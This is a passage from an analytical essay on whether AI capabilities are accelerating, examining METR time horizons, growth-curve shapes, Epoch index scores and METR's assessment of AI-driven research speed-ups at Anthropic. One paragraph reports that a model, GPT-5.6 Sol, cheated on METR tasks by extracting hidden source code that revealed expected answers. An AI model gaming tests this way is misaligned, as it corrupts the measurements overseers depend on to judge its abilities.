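The growth rate that seems normal to people also depends on which part of the record they look at. In one survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and hadn't mentioned advanced AI. Davidson would rely more on the recent, better data when forecasting the near future, and more on the long record for distant dates. Hilton's rule of using a period of past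 data as long as the forecast has much the same effect.

### Does every curve bend into an S?

Another candidate for the default is the S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Nothing can grow forever, so in the long run this is a better description than either of the others. The usual formula is

(dx/dt)/x = g·(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling and g the growth rate far below it. The growth rate depends on how much of the way to the ceiling x has come:

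| x as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate as a share of g |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

An observer who can measure the growth rate only to within 10% will see no slowdown until x is just over three doublings below the ceiling. Data from before that point fit a ceiling ten times or a million times higher equally well. A forecaster who assumes an S-curve can therefore expect growth to slow, but can't predict when without separate evidence about the ceiling.

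Alexander collects cases in which experts predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilize in countries where they went on falling. Year after year, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to flatten, but it continued. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons, and the next model's time horizon was well above it.

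Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The same essay includes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each replacing one that had reached its limit, but it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. In AI, new techniques have so far taken over when older ones slowed down, but they may not always arrive in time. World population is another counterexample, since anyone who predicted in 1960 that its growth rate would soon start falling was right within about a decade.

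The S-curve is also compatible with acceleration, because a trend can speed up for years before it flattens, as the forecasters themselves expect. The important question is whether the ceiling lies below or above the level of ability being forecast.

### How long does a trend last?

Alexander suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. For example, if the forecaster knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption soon is quite likely.

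The rule follows from assuming that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. We are then as likely to be in the first half as in the second. More generally, a trend of age a has a chance of

a/(a + r)

of lasting at least r more years. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old:

| Further years | Chance that the trend lasts at least that long |
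|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 33% |
| 63 | 10% |

This gives Alexander's figure of a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Seven years is the median of this distribution, and the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

The result depends on when the trend began. If it began with the faster growth of 2024, it is two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within another two. The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people pay most attention to a trend when it is most spectacular, which may be near its end. Forecasters also know something about what drives AI progress, such as planned spending on data centers, so they rarely have to rely on the rule alone.

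Lindy's law is also no reason to expect constant growth rather than acceleration. It estimates when a pattern will change, but not whether growth will then be faster or slower, and it would apply equally to a pattern of shrinking doubling times. A forecaster who uses it to defend an exponential trend should accept a 22% chance that the trend will break within two years, in either direction.

### Spreading weight over several shapes

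The shape of the growth curve hardly matters for the next few doublings. In the AI 2027 example, changing the shape moves the third doubling by 1.3 months, while varying the doubling time across the forecasters' 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months puts the third doubling anywhere from 7.5 to 27 months after the start. An exponential with a wide range of growth rates is a sensible default for that period. Over ten doublings or more, the shape can matter as much as the growth rate, so using an exponential as the default needs separate justification.

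A forecaster doesn't have to pick one shape, and AI 2027's time-horizon model mixed three. Small changes in the weights can then have odd effects. Here are Lifland's original weights and a slightly different set, using the earlier figures of 37, 73 and 168 months for the three shapes to reach a ten-year horizon:

| Weights (superexponential, exponential, subexponential) | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
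| 45%, 45%, 10% | 73 months | 66 months |
| 51%, 39%, 10% | 37 months | 64 months |

Moving six percentage points cuts the median in half but barely changes the average. The jump is less abrupt in a full simulation, where the other inputs vary too, but a single median can still hide an even split between two very different futures. The average wait is infinite if there is any chance that progress stops for good below the required level. Reporting the probability for each of several dates, along with the weight on each shape, is more informative.

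The weights should reflect reasons to expect each shape, and each shape commits a forecaster to something:

| Shape | What the forecaster has to believe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Research inputs keep growing at a steady rate, or opposing effects continue to cancel | Doubling times that keep changing in one direction |
| Superexponential | Tasks get easier to add, or AI's help outpaces the growing difficulty of research, up to the level that matters | Steady doubling times at horizons where the forecaster expected them to shrink |
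| S-curve | A ceiling lies below or near the level that matters | Undiminished growth past the supposed ceiling |
| Successive exponentials | Growth is mostly steady, but new methods occasionally raise the rate | Gradual acceleration with no new method behind it |

Hilton and Lifland can both accept that the trend has been faster since 2024, but Hilton expects the rate to fall back toward the long-term trend, while Lifland expects doubling times to keep getting shorter.

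## Do measurements of AI ability show acceleration?

On tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. The measurements do not yet show whether the rate of improvement is still increasing.

### METR's time horizons since March 2025

METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. After enlarging its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars, and the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, or 6.4 months.

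That average combines a period of slower growth with one of faster growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 (a doubling time of 7.6 months) but were now growing about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's series again in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time in that update at 3.6 months too.

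| AI model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks between measurements, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The horizon grew from 50 minutes to 40 hours, or 5.6 doublings, in at most 21 months, so the average doubling took less than four months. Differences between successive rows are much less informative. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the horizon, but the lower end of its interval is only slightly above the older model's estimate.

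The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all task lengths by the same factor doesn't change the trend's slope; only an error that grows with task length can. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, which outsiders can't test. Those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the true doubling time shorter than estimated.

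### Why METR runs out of tasks

METR needs plenty of tasks that an AI fails to locate its 50% horizon. METR (2026) noted in February that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts only 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite that METR used for Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

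METR's success formula shows what happens next. Suppose METR knows how often an AI succeeds on 16-hour tasks and extends the curve from there, using the slope of 0.70 that Hilton found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 24 hours |
| 70% | 37 hours |
| 80% | 63 hours |
| 90% | 141 hours |

With 19 tasks, two more successes raise the success rate by about ten percentage points, enough to move the horizon from 37 hours to 63. Repeating each task several times helps less than it would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected for independent runs. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so any horizon much above that is an extrapolation.

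Longer tasks are expensive to make. About four people typically attempt each task, so a 100-hour task would take about ten weeks of full-time paid work. METR already uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of its tasks that lack valid human times, and Cotra says this happens more often with long tasks.

Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that many tasks are really that long. A team can easily split up a month-long project, unlike the debugging of one small fault. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and many month-long projects may likewise be collections of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that reliably does two weeks of work might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough could take two months.

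Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty in these measurements. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, the median was over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week is close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March median, though the new tasks make the comparison imprecise.

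### Three readings of the faster trend

The drop in doubling time from seven months to less than four could be part of a single superexponential curve, or a steeper exponential could have replaced the old one in 2024. The speed-up could also be a temporary result of scaling up reinforcement learning, as Hilton and Kokotajlo thought. *METR Time Horizons* takes the same view and predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027.

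Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, the readings lead to very different places, but not at once:

| Reading | Doubling time from now on | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
| Steeper exponential | 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Temporary boost that ends now | 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |

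After a year, the top two rows differ by a factor of 1.4, less than METR's usual error bars. A return to the old pace would be easier to notice.

So far, the steeper exponential has fit the data best. Growth was about tenfold a year in both the January and November figures. The horizon doubled three times between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and if each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 3.6 months to 2.6. The steady growth rate is only mild evidence against a superexponential curve, because each published figure is an average over many models and would be slow to show a faster rate. The boost had not worn off by November either, though it still could in 2027.

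Judging by eye, Hilton put the probability of a superexponential fit to METR's data at no more than about 5%. Formal tests support acceleration slightly more, but not that particular curve. In its first paper, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted much better. That test used models up to March 2025, so it included little of the period of faster growth.

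The most thorough comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI took the early part of each series, fitted eight kinds of curve to it, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the test.

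Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, with one line for reasoning models and another, two to three times less steep, for the rest. On METR's measure, this means exponential growth followed by faster exponential growth. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't rule them out. The pair of lines also had some advantage from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose where to divide the models after reasoning models had already pulled ahead.

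Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, though it had only about a year of earlier results to compare with. The test gives an AI five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for. The measures that did accelerate cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because answers can be checked automatically.

### A detector tested on invented data

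Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a direct test for superexponential growth. The first derivative of AI ability is the speed of progress, and the second is the acceleration. Orban calls growth superexponential when the third derivative is positive, meaning that the acceleration is increasing.

An ordinary exponential passes this test. The third derivative of e^(kt) is k³·e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. So is the third derivative of t³, whose relative growth rate falls all the time. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink, but uses it as the criterion anyway. Another quantity in the paper would have been more useful:

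C‴·C/(C′·C″).

It equals 1 for every exponential, 1/3 for t³ and 3 for the simplest hyperbolic curve.

Orban then generated artificial series with exponential, flattening and "jolting" growth and ran a detector on them. With little noise, the detector found 95% of the true jolts and raised false alarms in 5% of the other series. With a lot of noise, it found 85% and raised false alarms in 15%. The tests used no real benchmark data, so the paper gives no evidence that AI progress is superexponential, and Orban says such evidence has to wait for suitable data. Estimating a third derivative from METR's few dozen models would also be hard, because each differentiation magnifies the noise.

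### A plateau predicted for 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's data to argue against acceleration. It fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, and growth slows after that. METR had placed that point far in the future.

The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's, but the comparison favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. Without the logarithm, missing the latest model's horizon by half an hour counts for far more than missing GPT-2's by a factor of a hundred. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the errors were measured on the same data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair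 and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make their own forecast.

Later models soon exceeded this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so if it lies near the curve, the ceiling is below about 4.6 hours, which is twice GPT-5's horizon. Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, is 5.3 hours.

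Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model, in which the horizon is a product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, with the steepest points estimated at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning models arrived and hid the slowdown. The projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

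Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the two-part model predicts less than that. METR's figure of about a working week is roughly twice the long-run projection. The plateau had not arrived by November, and the exponential with a seven-month doubling time that Ge and colleagues criticized was also too low.

Ge and colleagues could still be right about the general idea. They prove that if several technologies multiply each other's effects and each follows an S-curve, the total can look exponential until the last one levels off. The total's relative growth rate falls throughout, because each technology's does. METR's trend became steeper in 2024, so under this model a new technology must have entered then, and Ge and colleagues think it was reasoning. Adding another technology can make the model fit any later surprise, but then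 it no longer predicts when progress will slow.

### Is the bend real or a product of the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of October 2026 examines what a longer horizon means and doesn't test curve shapes over time. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated that relationship from results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Their main models predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 scores they tried.

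The faster trend is probably not an artifact of this flat stretch, which AIs could have crossed quickly without improving much. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so a bend in one series also appears in the other. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

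The result matters more for forecasting, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond 30 hours. Lifland expects another range where difficulty barely rises, which would make horizons shoot up while ability improves at its usual pace. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons will seem to stall.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, it would have reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

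OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached roughly the same score about a week later, so the jump is not limited to one company. But two models are too few to establish a steeper trend, and the scores themselves get revised. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier given GPT-6 Astra 166, three points lower than its score in the November newsletter. New results can shift old scores because the index fits all models and benchmarks together. Lee also gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

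Combining the index with METR's horizons gives a rough test of whether doublings of the horizon are getting easier. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by 19 points while the horizon rose from 2.3 hours to about 40 hours, or 4.1 doublings. This works out to 4.6 points per doubling, close to the five that Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. If the latest horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.1. That range is consistent with doublings having become modestly easier, but not much easier.

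### How AI 2027's predictions fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario overall at about 65% of the predicted pace for 2025 and about 75% after the July 2026 revision. These grades depend on how they combine the results. Counting each prediction separately, instead of averaging over categories, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
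|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the April 2025 model | – | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve on the website | – | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

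The last two rows describe the same measurements. Horizons were on schedule according to Lifland and Jurkovic's model, but a third slower than the incorrectly drawn curve the public saw. Estimates of how much AI speeds up software research were also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025.

Being on schedule in 2025 is weak evidence of acceleration, because the model's exponential and superexponential runs were still nearly the same then. The revision from 65% to 75% suggests that progress matched the scenario more closely in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, although Lifland and Kokotajlo call that analysis preliminary.

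### Do the horizons hold up in real work?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. Naam finds enormous gaps at 80% reliability:

| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index converted into METR horizons, same models | 33 | 41 |
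| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Capabilities index converted, best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate in the bottom row is 26.7 hours. Dividing by the ratios gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

Some of the gap comes from the conversion. With the slope used earlier, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. If METR's working week is a 50% horizon, as its headline figures usually are, Naam's conversion is too high by a factor of two or three. The top row is the fairest comparison because it matches each company's data with its own models. It also answers the objection, which Naam discusses in an addendum, that Anthropic may be far ahead.

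Another objection there concerns impossible tasks. Some requests in real work may fail whatever the AI's ability, perhaps because information is missing. Even a small share of these ruins an 80% horizon. Take an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as before:

| Share of tasks that always fail | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 5 hours |
| 15% | 2.6 hours |
| 19% | 31 minutes |
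| 20% | none |

When 19% of tasks always fail, the 50% horizon falls only from 40 hours to 25, so it would be a better basis for comparison. Whether such failures should count depends on whether a person would have succeeded at those tasks.

The people who make or use the benchmarks already knew about gaps like this. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Lifland's ten-year requirement in AI 2027 already allowed for a factor of 20 between METR's scale and real work. Naam's matched ratios are about twice that. The extra factor of two requires one more doubling, which takes under four months at the present pace.

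Naam's other claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict, is more damaging to the forecasts. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain the slow growth, because it would lower the horizon without changing its growth rate. Staff may have given better models harder work, which would hold the measured horizon down. The period is also short. METR's trend predicts that horizons would slightly more than double in those four months, and errors of that size are common in horizon estimates.

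Other tests also indicate that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal writes that OpenAI's own data show the same weakness in work that needs judgment.

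These results concern the level of ability, and a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the forecasts. If real-work horizons stay 40 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they reach any given length 5.3 doublings later, or about 19 months at the present pace. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, the delay grows every year, and the speed-up since 2024 has occurred mainly on tasks that a computer can check.

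## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Benchmark scores can rise faster because AI is helping with the research, or because a company is buying more computing power or hiring more people. Telling these causes apart requires looking inside the companies. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

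### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

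Most of METR's team thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR never asked to try the unreleased models, so its estimate depends on Anthropic's records and staff.

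According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. Publishing them might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

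The exact factor matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted parts.

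In its public August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but still below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

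### Twice as fast on which scale?

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how many points a year the scores gained before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
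| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the tasks are, and the difficulty assumption makes a large difference. Moving the zero of the scale or changing the size of its units doesn't affect the ratio between two slopes, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others does. If each point gained since October 2025 took only half as much progress as an earlier one, the speed-up would almost disappear. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well.

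Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations from METR of the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The difference matters because a company that caught up after a slow stretch would produce the same graph as one that AI had sped up.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger family of models than the earlier Opus, with the same pace before and after. The internal models that followed don't fit that explanation. Adding the latest ones also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

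A jump could still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Multiplying the old slope by 1.63 would give about 25 points a year, and the jump would account for the rest. This matters for forecasts because a company can't count on another jump every year.

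METR also compared only two periods, and a single year at the new rate says little about whether the pace keeps rising.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR is therefore less likely to have simply found what it already believed.

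### AI or more experiments?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, and we split the doubling 80/20 into two factors that multiply to 2, AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else contributed 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. Other causes probably played a large part. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

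Training is only one use of computing power, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR did not rule out extra experiment compute. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

L^0.55·E^0.45,

where L is labor and E is experiment compute. With E at twice its trend level and nothing else changed, overall progress comes out 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic must have raised E above trend, because more productive researchers have more ideas worth testing, and a company that left them waiting for chips would be wasting their time.

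In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further by assuming that Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to AI's help. Under that assumption, labor accounts for 55% of their joint effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, which lowers AI's factor from 1.74 to about 1.36.

The incentive is real, but Tadepalli infers the extra compute from it and has no record of what Anthropic did. Chips are scarce, and a chip used for an experiment can't also serve customers or train the next model. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but checking the inference would require the share that went to experiments each month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding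 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how the company allocates its compute, which would help if the figures included months before October 2025.

"Due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then in one sense AI caused both the extra labor and the extra experiments, since the company would have had neither without it. METR's 80% could then be right even if Tadepalli is right about the chips. The split between labor and compute still matters a great deal for what happens next. An acceleration that needs more experiment compute at every step can go only as fast as the company can get chips, while one that comes from labor alone could continue on the chips it already has.

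### The labor uplift behind a doubled pace

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra estimates how much.

Effective compute combines software with training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of effective compute's growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

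Software progress needs experiments as well as labor. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on the two, the increase in labor has to be the square of the increase in software progress, which gives a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Ideas also get harder to find, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it would have to be about 10 by now, but says that much more or much less is plausible. An example supports this guess. Suppose software used to triple in efficiency every year, and has now improved two to three times as fast for six months. With Lifland's median value for how quickly ideas get harder to find (β = 0.315), the necessary uplift rises from between 4 and 9 to between 6 and 18.

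The calculation is very sensitive to its starting point, however. These are the uplifts for other values of the overall speed-up, with equal weights throughout and before allowing for harder ideas:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up of software progress | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

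METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could mean anything from AI being a useful assistant to AI completely transforming the work. Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so researchers think and read, as well as type, ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less.

### What the staff say

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's employees reported an even larger speedup. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated figure of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

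Self-reported speedups deserve little weight. People remember finishing a week's work in a day and tend to forget the afternoon they spent waiting for a training run. Tadepalli took eight hours to write a review of METR's findings that would have taken a working week without AI, and admits being tempted to report a fivefold uplift, though most of Tadepalli's work hasn't sped up nearly that much. Asking for a multiple may also push the answers up, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

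METR had found problems with self-reports before. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a METR trial in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

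### What researchers would give up for AI

It may be better to ask what researchers would give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold speedup of researchers by AI to explain Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli then calculated that, if the speedup is really that large, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than go without frontier AI.

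The compute figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. An uplift of u multiplies software progress by u^0.55, and a company that loses compute until it is back where it started keeps a share of u^(−0.55/0.45). The staff figure works if doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as having four times as many people, so that the share of staff kept is 1/u². Here is the same calculation for other uplifts:

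| Labor uplift | Staff worth giving up | Experiment compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99% | 95% |

Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject the trades in the lower rows. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which Tadepalli calculates would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

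The agreement between the two answers is reassuring, since people guessing wildly would have no reason to match a formula they hadn't seen. But the uplift is relative to GPT-5.2, not to having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already doubled a researcher's output, a further uplift of 1.3 would make 2.6 altogether. The survey also covers a different company from the one METR studied. And a team that loses colleagues loses things that aren't in the formula, such as their knowledge of how the systems work, so a researcher could refuse to part with 98% of their colleagues and still be seven times faster. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, but not much higher.

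### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler timelines model at METR, asked how much eight times as much code would speed up research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a Cobb-Douglas model with code and everything else as the two inputs gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

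One might expect the answer to depend on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. It hardly does, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

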